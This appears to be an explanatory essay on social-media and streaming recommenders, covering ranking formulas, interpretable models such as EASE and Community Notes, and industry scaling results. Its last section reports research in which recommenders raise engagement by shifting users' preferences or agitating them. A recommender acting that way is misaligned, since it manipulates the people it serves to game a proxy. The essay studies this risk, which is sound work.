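# Simple or capable recommenders: which to prefer when users cannot check the system

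## What does a recommender do, and who can see how it works?

A recommender is a computer system that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the opening screens of Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Netflix and Amazon. Platforms use them because users have time to look at only a small part of what is available. By 2016, just before Instagram began ranking its feed, its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in it.

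Early recommenders were easy to describe. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces the first large one to Amazon in the late 1990s. Amazon used collaborative filtering, which showed shoppers who bought a product what its other buyers had also bought. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes that logic as relatively legible to the people it affected. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed with EdgeRank, a formula whose numbers engineers set by hand. It combined how much the user seemed to care about the person posting, the type of post, and its age.

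Modern recommenders instead use machine learning to look for patterns in records of what users do. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Very little human judgement about what makes a good recommendation goes into the design of these systems.

### How a post reaches the screen

A short video about mending a bicycle can reach a user who has never heard of the person who posted it, by much the same route on every large platform. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together this route in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, using company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

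The video first has to pass moderation, where automated filters check it for nudity, spam and other material the platform bars, and remove it or mark it for a lower ranking later if they find any. Next comes candidate generation, also called retrieval, which cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that this user might want (X gathers about 1,700). Speed matters more than accuracy here, so platforms often use a small model that imitates the larger one used later. The bicycle video might get through because people with viewing histories like this user's watched it to the end.

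The system then ranks the candidates. For each one, learned models estimate the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it, linger over it and so on, all of which platforms call engagement. Platforms train these models on past behaviour, and only for accuracy. A value formula then turns the estimates into a single score, and the system sorts the candidates by score.

A list built this way tends to be repetitive, because the system places each item without regard to its neighbours. The system therefore re-ranks the list. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts from the same author. A separate recommender chooses the advertisements that go between the posts. If the bicycle video is still on the list after these steps, it appears on the screen, perhaps in fourth place.

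### Predictions and the value formula

The ranking step has two parts that are easy to run together. In its simplest form, the score of a candidate *c* is

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + w₃p₃(c) + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for Instagram's feed, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms. The predictions come from large learned models, while the weights are settings. Meta can change the formula within hours.

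The table below scores two candidate posts for the same user, a friend's holiday photo and an angry complaint about the local council. The probabilities are invented. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, and the last two columns give the score under two different weights for a reshare.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score if a reshare counts 30 | Score if a reshare counts 1.5 |
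|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.403 |
| Council complaint | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

When a reshare has a weight of 30, the complaint ranks first, and three quarters of its score comes from the 2 per cent chance that the user will reshare it. When the weight is 1.5, the photo ranks first. The order flips at a weight of about 11, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

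A better predictor can also reverse the order. Suppose a new model has learned that this user rarely reshares, and it lowers the complaint's reshare estimate from 0.020 to 0.004. Even at a weight of 30, the complaint now scores only 0.32, and the photo ranks above it. The user sees the same feed as she did with the lower weight, but the better model corrected a mistake about her, whereas the lower weight changed what the platform counts as a good result.

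Facebook has used both reshare weights. According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, its 2018 formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and in 2020 it cut the weight to 1.5. Narayanan suspects that this change also backfired, because comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments.

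Real formulas are longer than the example. Some weights are negative, such as the one for clicks on "See Fewer Posts Like This", and some terms don't predict engagement, such as a penalty for news that is probably low-quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments. Instagram sets its weights through an automated search on live traffic to try to raise a few company-wide metrics.

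Even a short sum can behave in ways that are hard to guess from its formula. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking. For someone who likes posts often, the like term is therefore large for every candidate post, whatever the post itself adds. Meta's engineers have been adding terms that compare a prediction with a baseline. One such term, which needed no new model, compared the predicted viewing time with the post's average. It raised the number of posts people saw by 0.665 per cent and moved photos, carousels and shorter material up the feed.

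Some newer systems no longer separate prediction from the objective. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system in which a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, composes the whole homepage title by title. Netflix still has to decide what counts as success. A series that someone finishes in one night earns a higher reward than ten minutes of a film, and an abandoned title earns a negative reward. But training builds those rewards into the network, whose output for each title is already an estimate of its value. The running system has no separate action weights to adjust, so a change to the reward takes effect only through further training. In a live test, GenPage raised the engagement metric that Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24 per cent.

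Most companies have not gone this far, and the separate ranking step will remain in use for some time. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that generative models of this family usually serve as the retrieval stage, followed by an ordinary ranker. Even OneRec, which pioneered replacing the whole pipeline, did best as a source of candidates. Showing its own top results changed time in the app by 0.01 per cent, while letting a second model choose among 512 of its suggestions added 0.54 per cent.

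### Capability, interpretability and disclosure

Capability is how well a recommender predicts users' behaviour and finds items that raise the quantity its owner set it to maximise. It is always relative to that quantity. Before 2012 YouTube maximised clicks, and the site filled with clickbait thumbnails. A more capable system with the same target would presumably have found more of them. Recommenders are also not very capable in absolute terms. In 2023 people engaged with less than 1 per cent of what most platforms recommended to them, and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok.

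An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow from input to output. EdgeRank is interpretable because anyone given the closeness score and the post's type and age could work out why the post ranked where it did. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) treats interpretability as specific to each field, so there is no universal test, but it often means having few parts, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow its workings even with the code and all the learned numbers. The version of GenPage that Netflix first tested has about 200 million such numbers.

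Rudin uses the term "black box" for both a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and a function that a company keeps secret. Disclosure, which means publishing facts about a system such as its code, its inputs or its main settings, solves only the problem of secrecy. It can also be partial, as when X published much of its recommender's code but not the model that does the ranking. If Netflix published all of GenPage's parameters, anyone with the hardware could run the model, but nobody could follow why it ranked a particular film third. *Why should I not follow you?* (Polleti, de Souza and Cozman, 2020) draws the same distinction between having access to every element of a system and understanding its output. Facebook's reshare weight, by contrast, was a single number that was easy to understand, but outsiders learned it only from a leak.

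An explanation is a separate account of why a model gave an output, and it may not match what the model did. In Rudin's example from the courts, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record and never use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race, but it would be a false account of how the first one worked. Explanations in recommenders are often less detailed than that. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 users and 10 practitioners of Chinese platforms for restaurants, travel and other local services, where items carried labels such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users had not noticed the labels or found them too vague to help.

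Manipulation is influence that serves the system's objective and that the user does not knowingly accept. The exact definition is disputed, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) traces the competing definitions to different views of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

### Why a user cannot check a feed

A user sees only the posts that the system selected, not the hundreds it scored and left out or the feed that another formula would have given her. If her screen is full of angry posts, she cannot tell whether her friends were angry that day, the predictor predicted that she would like reading them, or the weight on reshares is high.

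The difficulty grows over months because her tastes change too. Someone who watched no cooking videos in January but watches an hour of them a day in June may have developed a new interest that the app then served. Or the app may have caused the interest, which would make it a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from the recommender's choices. To tell which happened, she would need to know what she would have wanted in June if the app had shown her something else, but she has experienced only what it did show her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines preference shift using the same comparison, as the distance between a person's expected preferences under the actual system and under a reference system over the same period.

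Her tastes in January are not an adequate substitute because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people change without any manipulation, and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Her viewing record is not enough either. A person may watch a video only because it was eye-catching, without preferring videos of that kind, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) observes that a system working from behaviour alone cannot distinguish this from a real preference.

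Platforms get around this problem by running experiments. To test their new terms, Chen and colleagues at Meta randomly assigned Instagram users to different formulas, with 3 per cent of traffic in each group. Over seven days, they could detect changes of a few hundredths of one per cent in how often people opened the app. A change that small adds up to a great many visits across Instagram, but no individual could notice it in her own habits. Even platforms have trouble measuring slow effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, and Narayanan notes that companies can seldom run a test for even six months.

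Most of the users whom Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed were hardly troubled by the lack of transparency, since the stakes of a restaurant suggestion are low. One wanted transparency only when something went wrong, to find out whether the system was incompetent or was making mistakes on purpose for profit, which a user cannot tell from the feed alone.

### Who can see what

In the European Union, who can see how a recommender works depends largely on the Digital Services Act, which places special duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) sets out most of the relevant provisions. The table combines these with the access people have in practice.

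| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own feed, some controls, a plain-language account of the main parameters | Scores, weights, rejected candidates, other people's feeds |
| Outside researcher | Outputs gathered through test accounts, scraping or volunteers; for vetted researchers, some non-public data | Source code, learned models, live settings |
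| Appointed auditor | Data and answers that the platform must supply for a yearly audit | Later changes to the system |
| Regulator | On demand, an explanation of the system's design and logic | Changes it has not asked about |
| Engineer | Code, settings, logs, results of experiments | Why a large model made a given prediction; slow effects on users |

The plain-language account is less informative than it sounds. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public page last updated in June 2026, lists predictions such as how likely the user is to open the profile of a post's author, along with some of the signals behind each one. One signal is "The ratio of engagement counter to vpvd", but the page does not define "vpvd". It also gives no weights. Without the weights, a reader of the earlier example could not have said whether the photo or the complaint would come first, even if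 they knew all the actions. The page does direct users to a "Following" button, which shows posts in an order that is not personalized. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one such non-profiling feed, which is ordered without data about the individual, for example by time.

Researchers mostly study recommenders from outside. In a black-box audit, they see only a system's inputs and outputs, often by running accounts that pose as ordinary users. Code audits, in which they read the source code, are rare. Article 40(4) of the Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data they need to study systemic risks, and it neither mentions nor excludes source code. Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works. Article 37 requires a yearly audit at the platform's expense.

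Engineers have the best view of how a recommender works, but their view is limited. The Facebook staff who gave reshares a weight of 30 could inspect every part of the system, but the company did not recognise the trouble with viral posts until the following year. Practitioners in the study by Chen, Piao and colleagues described their deep models as accurate but opaque, and said that fear of helping competitors was another reason they said little about them. The models' opacity affects both engineers and users, and secrecy also keeps users from seeing what engineers see.

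### What "simpler" can mean

People who ask for a simpler recommender may want any of four things. The first is a simpler model, one that a person can follow, instead of a neural network. The second is a simpler objective, with a few stated weights instead of the hundreds of terms now used. The third is a shorter optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead a system counts the consequences of what it shows. A myopic system counts only the next response. The horizon could matter because, as Carroll and colleagues explain, a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in one step, but a sufficiently capable one that plans over many steps could try to shift a user gradually. The fourth is fewer inputs, so that the feed depends on the time of posting and the accounts a person follows, and not on data such as how long they paused over a photograph.

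A recommender can be simple in some of these respects and not in others. A list of posts from followed accounts, newest first, is simple in all four. A huge network that predicts the next click and ranks only by that prediction has a simple objective and the shortest possible horizon, but nobody can follow how it works. A formula as readable as EdgeRank could draw on all the data a platform holds about someone. Each kind of simplicity may also make the feed worse at finding what people want. The question is whether users who cannot check a recommender are better off accepting that loss, and for which kind of simplicity.

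## How much quality is lost with a model people can follow?

Users lose nothing by having an interpretable model if it predicts as well as an opaque one. If it predicts much worse, they can follow the model but get a feed that suits them less. Statisticians have argued for decades about which case is more common, mostly with credit scores and medical risks in mind. The evidence on recommenders is mixed. Simple models have often matched neural networks on public datasets, but larger neural networks keep beating smaller ones in companies' own systems.

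### The argument from many good models

In a 2001 essay contrasting traditional statistics with machine learning, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He also observed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect.

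Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the second observation undermines the first. Data about people are noisy, because people with identical records often go on to behave differently. In noisy data, complicated models fit accidents that do not recur, so an analyst who tests her models on fresh data ends up with less complicated ones. Noise also leaves many models with about the same error. In Rudin's picture, these good models form a region in the space of all possible models, and a large region contains whole neighbourhoods around its complicated models. Simple models can usually approximate complicated ones, so some simple models will lie inside those neighbourhoods and be about as accurate as the rest.

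A definition in Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, makes the disagreement more precise. Let L(h) be the error of a model h, and let h* be the model with the smallest error. The accurate set contains every model for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that someone is willing to put up with. Accuracy and interpretability conflict only if this set contains no interpretable model. The answer therefore depends partly on the data and partly on how large a loss counts as negligible.

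Rudin's confidence comes from practice as well as theory. From 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Elaborate methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard method based on a weighted sum. Because the power company's engineers could read the regression, they could point out faults in the data. Similarly, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that the company's scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, provided that "simple" includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a small decision tree or a sum of curves with one curve for each input.

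Rudin limits this claim to noisy problems. Neural networks have done better at recognising images and processing language, where the right answer is seldom in doubt. A feed shares features with both kinds of problem. Its outcomes are very noisy, since people ignore nearly everything that platforms recommend and may skip a video on Monday that they would have watched on Tuesday, so an interpretable model should do well. But a feed's inputs are very different from those in a credit file. Hoadley's models used between 27 and 36 facts about each applicant, whereas a recommender deals with thousands or millions of items, the order in which a person saw them, and often the pictures and words inside them.

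Platforms also have reason to set the tolerance ε very low. A hospital might give up half a per cent of accuracy for a scorecard that its doctors can read, but Netflix reported a gain of 0.24 per cent as a success for GenPage. With a tolerance that small, the accurate set may hold very few models, and the many-good-models argument is much weaker.

### A linear recommender that rivalled neural networks

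The best-known test case is EASE, a model whose training code is only a few lines long. Steck introduced it in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (2019) while working at Netflix.

Suppose a service records which films its users watched in a table X, with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a 1 wherever the user watched the film. EASE learns only a second table, B, with a row and a column for each film. The entry B_ij is the weight that having watched film i adds to the score of film j. To score film j for a user, the model adds up the weights from all the films she has watched.

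Training looks for the table B whose scores, XB, best reproduce the viewing record:

minimise ‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖², with B_jj = 0 for every film j

The first term is the sum of squared differences between the record and the scores. The second term penalises large weights to keep the model from fitting coincidences, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The diagonal of B is set to zero so that no film is used to predict itself. Otherwise, B could reproduce the record perfectly without capturing which films go together.

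A neural network has to approach its best weights by many small adjustments, but this problem has an exact solution. Introduce a multiplier γ_j for each zero on the diagonal and set the derivative to zero. The result is

(XᵀX + λI)B = XᵀX − diag(γ)

Here XᵀX is a table of counts. Its diagonal gives the number of people who watched each film, and its other entries give the number who watched each pair. Now write P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, so that XᵀX = P⁻¹ − λI. Multiplying both sides by P gives

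B = I − P·diag(γ + λ)

Each diagonal entry of B must be zero, so 1 − P_jj(γ_j + λ) = 0, and γ_j + λ must equal 1/P_jj. For any two different films, then,

B_ij = −P_ij / P_jj

A case with two films shows what the weights mean. Ten people watched a western, eight watched a comedy, and six watched both. With λ = 2,

XᵀX + λI = [12 6; 6 10] and P = (1/84) × [10 −6; −6 12]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The weight from the western to the comedy is 6/12, or 0.5, and the weight from the comedy to the western is 6/10, or 0.6. Both are easy to recognise. Six of the western's ten viewers also watched the comedy, a share of 0.6, and the penalty shrinks it to 6/(10 + 2). Six of the comedy's eight viewers watched the western, a share of 0.75, which shrinks to 6/(8 + 2).

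Steck compared EASE with earlier models on three public datasets, testing on users who were not in the training data. The table gives NDCG@100, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a person actually chose appear near the top of a list of 100.

| Model | MovieLens | Netflix Prize | Million Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same popular items for everyone | 0.191 | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| SLIM, an older linear model | 0.401 | 0.379 | Training did not finish |
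| EASE | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.389 |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network | 0.426 | 0.386 | 0.316 |

The network scored higher than EASE only on MovieLens, by 0.006, or about 1.4 per cent of its score. A tolerance of 0.01 would put both models in the accurate set, but a tolerance of 0.002 would exclude EASE. On the song data, EASE scored 23 per cent higher. Popular songs are a poor guide to what any one listener in that dataset likes, and Steck suspects that the networks' middle layers were too narrow to capture individual tastes. Training EASE on the Netflix data took less than two minutes.

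### Can a person follow EASE?

EASE is linear but large. The MovieLens data covers 20,108 films, so B has about 404 million weights, twice as many as the version of GenPage that Netflix first tested. A catalogue of a million videos would need a trillion weights.

A single recommendation is still fairly easy to trace. The average MovieLens user in Steck's data had about 73 films on record, so a film's score for that user is the sum of about 73 weights, and a person could list them to see which ones mattered. A large neural network has no comparable list, because the effect of each film depends on all the others in the user's history.

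It is harder to see why a weight has the value it does. Suppose the service adds a thriller to the two films above. Ten people watched it, including eight of the western's viewers and seven of the comedy's. When EASE trains on all three films, the weight from the western to the comedy falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although the same number of people watched both. The thriller now accounts for much of the overlap, with a weight of 0.45 towards the comedy. On MovieLens, each weight depends in this way on the records of 20,108 films. About 60 per cent of the weights are negative. A reader might think a negative weight means that fans of one film dislike another, when it may only correct for films that the model would otherwise count twice.

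Older nearest-neighbour methods do not have this problem. One of them measures the similarity of two films by dividing the number of people who watched both by the square root of the product of their audience sizes. For the western and the comedy, that is 6/√(10 × 8), or 0.67, and adding a thriller does not change it. If the service kept only the ten nearest neighbours of each film, it would need about 200,000 similarities for MovieLens, and it could justify each one with the three counts used to calculate it.

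In Steck's results for a smaller MovieLens dataset, a plain item-to-item method scored 0.596 on a similar measure and EASE scored 0.626, so the more readable model did about 5 per cent worse. Steck also tried setting all the negative weights in EASE to zero, which removes the weights that are hardest to interpret. This lowered the scores in the table by between 3 and 5 per cent. These losses are modest, but they were measured on historical records of films and songs, and a video app has far more data to learn from.

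### Community Notes

X's system for deciding which notes to attach to misleading posts is the closest thing to a checkable ranking system on a major platform. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. By October 2024, they had written 1.28 million notes and given more than 78 million ratings.

A rater can call a note "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", which the system records as 0, 0.5 or 1. As *Community Notes by X* explains, a model then accounts for each rating as a sum of four terms:

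predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is a constant for the whole system. The second, i_u, measures how generous rater u is in general. The third, i_n, is specific to the note and serves as its helpfulness score. The last term multiplies a number for the rater's viewpoint by a number for the note's viewpoint, so it is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The model estimates both viewpoint numbers from the ratings alone.

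Training fits all these numbers to the ratings, with a heavier penalty on μ, i_u and i_n than on the viewpoints. The model therefore explains approval by shared viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high score of its own only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X's published guide sets the threshold score for showing a note at 0.40.

The table below has invented numbers for two notes. Each note has 90 raters whose viewpoint is +1 and 10 whose viewpoint is −1. The constant μ is 0.2, and all the raters are equally generous, so i_u is 0.

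| | Note's score | Note's viewpoint | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Average rating | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | No |
| Note B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | Yes |

A simple average would prefer note A, which delights the majority and which the minority rejects. The model prefers note B.

X publishes both the code and the ratings for Community Notes. *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, points out that anyone can download the data, run the algorithm and confirm that the result matches the site. By 2025 the published code fitted several versions of the model to different groups of raters and different topics, and X had begun to let AI programs write notes, though human ratings still decided which ones appeared. Meta now runs a similar scheme on Facebook, Instagram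 and Threads, and its *Community Notes* page also describes rating patterns as a clue to whether contributors hold different views.

People can check Community Notes in two ways. First, the four terms have plain meanings, so a reader can understand why note B appeared and note A did not. Second, outsiders can run the program to get the scores, though nobody could work them out by hand from tens of millions of ratings. Running the program needs only public code and data, so this check would work for an opaque model too.

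A personal feed would be hard to run this way. Community Notes makes one yes-or-no decision about each note and shows the result to everyone, so it is not strictly a recommender. Its raters also know that X will publish their ratings under aliases, whereas the equivalent data for TikTok would be everyone's viewing history.

### What the reproducibility studies found

EASE's results were among several at the time that reflected badly on neural recommenders. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 papers that had proposed new neural methods at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. When code or data was missing, they wrote to the researchers and waited 30 days for a reply. They could reproduce seven of the 18.

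They then compared each of the seven with much simpler methods, including nearest neighbours, a random walk between users and items, and a list of the most popular items. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method, whereas researchers promoting a new network often do too little of this tuning. Six of the seven networks did not consistently beat the simple methods. The seventh did, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

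One of the six, Collaborative Memory Networks, put the right item in its top five 68.7 per cent of the time on data from Pinterest, compared with 70.2 per cent for a version of the random walk. On product reviews from the site Epinions, the network's rate was 42 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for showing everybody the same popular products.

In a larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, the same group (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) reached much the same result. They could reproduce 12 of 26 papers, and simpler methods outperformed 11 of the 12. In eight cases, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours were enough to do so. The one network that clearly beat the simpler methods did so on only one dataset.

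Some of the methods this literature calls "simple" are not interpretable. The simple methods in the 2021 study included matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a list of learned numbers that have no stated meaning. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built *SimpleX* from the same kind of numbers, and it beat most of 29 rivals across 11 datasets, mainly because they changed how it was trained. SimpleX takes little compute to run, but a person could not follow why it ranked one book above another. The wins of nearest-neighbour methods are better evidence about interpretability, because a person can follow those methods.

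The two reproducibility studies are now dated. They tested methods from 2015 to 2018, offline, on public datasets that were often small. Epinions, for example, had about 660,000 observations. Neural recommenders have changed a great deal since then, and many now learn from sequences of events, much as a language model learns from text.

On public data, an older, lighter model still sometimes beats newer ones. In *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, SASRec, with 11 recent methods that generate a code for the next item piece by piece. SASRec beat eight of the 11 on a dataset of short videos and five on Yelp reviews, but only two on video games, where the best new method scored twice as high as SASRec. SASRec is itself a neural network, so these results are evidence about complexity, not about whether people can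 follow the model.

The same study may help explain why companies see different results. Enlarging one design's network from small to large lowered its score on a video game dataset from 0.0276 to 0.0166. On a bigger dataset of short videos, the middle-sized network clearly beat the small one, and the large one was only slightly worse than the middle-sized one. Large networks need a great deal of data to outperform smaller ones, and platforms have far more data than any public dataset contains.

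### Results from industry

Netflix now trains a recommender on two trillion events from its users' histories, about as many as the word fragments used to train a large language model. In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) describe how they enlarged its central network from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right title comes first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third, and so on.

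Size helped some tasks much more than others. The researchers fitted a curve to each task,

P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a)

where N is the number of parameters and P₀ is the ceiling that the score approaches as the network grows. They then ran the large system alongside the live service for a week on data from a million users, who never saw its recommendations.

| Task | Fitted ceiling | Gain of the large system over the small one |
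|---|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 0.311 | 22.5% |
| Short-term engagement | 0.604 | 11.3% |
| Viewing driven by timing or availability | about 1 | 7.4% |

The best models were already close to the limit of how well short-term engagement can be predicted, so an even bigger network would add little there. Netflix also changed how the system trained and how it handled new titles, so the gains in the table do not come from size alone. Even so, they suggest that a weaker model would lose the most quality in predicting long-term personal taste, which is harder to learn than demand for new releases. A model can predict that demand from what everyone else is watching.

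Other engineering choices can matter as much as capability. Services often save a list of recommendations and show it hours later. Xu and colleagues found that a 24-hour delay lowered the score for short-term engagement by 31 per cent, nearly three times the gain from the larger system. A simple model with fresh data might therefore do better on that task than a huge model whose lists are stale.

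Researchers at Meta find that improvement with scale is regular enough to forecast. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, report that prediction error in several families of recommender follows a power law,

Loss = a × N^b × D^c

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and the fitted exponents b and c are negative. With an exponent of −0.01, to take an invented value, doubling the model would cut the error by 0.7 per cent, and doubling it again would cut the remainder by another 0.7 per cent. That sounds like very little, but the paper puts the typical return on a 0.1 per cent cut in error at more than 0.5 per cent on a platform's main business metrics.

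The Meta researchers also warn against trusting small trials. In one experiment, they gave a recommender based on a language model the genre of each film as input. This made its recommendations worse when it was trained on a small share of the data and better when it was trained on all of it. By the same reasoning, a readable model that matches a neural network on a small dataset may not match it at full scale. The power laws come from offline tests on advertising clicks and film ratings, and all the models tested were opaque.

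The largest gain in a live test comes from a new ranking model for the homepage of a large shopping platform run by Alibaba's international arm, described in *LazFormer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The model first learns to predict the next product in a shopper's history, as a language model predicts the next word, and then learns to rank. In a two-week test on real shoppers, it raised the total value of sales by 9.85 per cent, orders by 3.38 per cent and product page views by 5.21 per cent.

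These are big effects for a change of model that no shopper would have noticed. But they do not show how much quality is lost with a readable model, because neither company tested one. LazFormer, which has five layers, replaced a transformer with three, and Netflix likewise compared a large neural network with a small one. If a readable model did no better than Alibaba's old transformer, the company would lose at least that 9.85 per cent by using one, and possibly much more. A direct test would give randomly chosen users the best nearest-neighbour or additive model that engineers could build, with the same catalogue and value formula as everyone else.

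The offline figures from Alibaba show how small an ε companies work with. Li and colleagues measured how often a model scores a product that a shopper clicked above one that she did not. The best earlier model did this 76.6 per cent of the time and LazFormer 77.4 per cent. Li and colleagues regard a gain of a tenth of a percentage point as significant. Few people who design credit scorecards would insist on a gain that small, and few interpretable models would be accepted under such a standard if they were even slightly worse.

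### What the gains measure

All these numbers measure behaviour. An offline test scores a model on how well it predicts what people went on to choose, often from options an earlier system had shown them. If a user would have loved a film but never came across it, recommending it counts as a mistake. Live tests avoid that problem, but they measure clicks, orders and time spent, and a rise in any of these can be good or bad for the user.

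LazFormer's results don't show whether it served shoppers better. Sales value rose faster than the number of orders, so the average order was worth about 6 per cent more. Shoppers may have found better products, or the system may have steered them towards more expensive ones. Shoppers also viewed nearly 2 per cent more product pages for each order, which could mean that browsing had become more enjoyable or that finding the right thing took longer. To tell these explanations apart, Alibaba would have to ask the shoppers, or look at returns, complaints and whether people were still glad of the purchase a month later.

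Fazelpour criticises the common assumption that when a model becomes less accurate, people lose an equal amount of whatever they wanted accuracy for. How much they lose depends on whether what the model predicts is a good measure of what they care about, and on how the rest of the system uses the prediction. Lower accuracy would probably hurt a listener with unusual tastes in music, because a weak recommender suggests hits instead of finding obscure songs that she likes.

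A more accurate model can make recommendations worse when it predicts a poor target. Facebook's formula, for example, once put heavy weight on reshares. A more accurate model of resharing would have made that feed better at finding posts about to go viral, including misinformation.

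## Could a less capable recommender be safer?

A recommender can raise its score by finding items that people want, but it can also do so by changing what people want. If more capable recommenders are better at both, users who cannot check a system might be safer with a weaker one, even though its recommendations would suit them less well. The argument runs as follows:

1. A recommender maximises a proxy, which is a measurable quantity, such as clicks, that stands in for what users want.
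2. A stronger optimiser finds more ways to raise the proxy by changing users.
3. Nobody outside the company can detect this.
4. Users should therefore prefer the weaker system.

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations and mathematical proofs. It supports the point about proxies and shows that some stronger systems change users more. But the effect depends heavily on how far ahead a system looks, and short-sighted or very crude systems can change users too.

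### Clicks as a proxy for what people want

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can raise its score for predicting clicks in two ways. It can make better predictions, which is presumably what its designers wanted, or it can change its users until they are easier to predict.

Adding up engagement over time causes a further problem, because the person being measured may change along the way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example with two states of mind, which could describe someone who is sometimes calm and sometimes agitated. When she is calm, quiet items are worth 5 to her and inflammatory items 0. When she is agitated, she reacts more strongly to everything, so quiet items are worth 25 and inflammatory items 20. Inflammatory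 items make her agitated, and quiet items calm her down.

She prefers quiet items by the same margin in both states. But a system that shows her only quiet items collects 5 a step, while one that shows her inflammatory items collects 0 on the first step and 20 on each step after that. Agitating her therefore yields a higher total over two or more steps. A platform could reach this result even if it measured her reactions perfectly.

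### Do stronger systems change users more?

An incentive to change users has no effect on a system that cannot discover it. A recommender that learns only from the next click has no direct way to find out that changing someone's tastes today would bring more clicks next month. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and tested whether changes in training could reveal it.

In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore always defect, which scores −½ per round, although constant cooperation would score 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it represents giving up a click now to change the user and benefit later.

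Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only for the current round, but large populations often ended up cooperating because learners that had cooperated scored better and were copied more often.

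One kind of learner failed the test even without this outer process, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It then received the benefit of that earlier cooperation and credited it to the current move.

The same group simulated a simple news service in which a small neural network predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article raises the user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often, so every recommender in the simulation changes its audience. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests moved faster and further. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change only among those that predicted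 more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that level, it caused less change than ordinary training.

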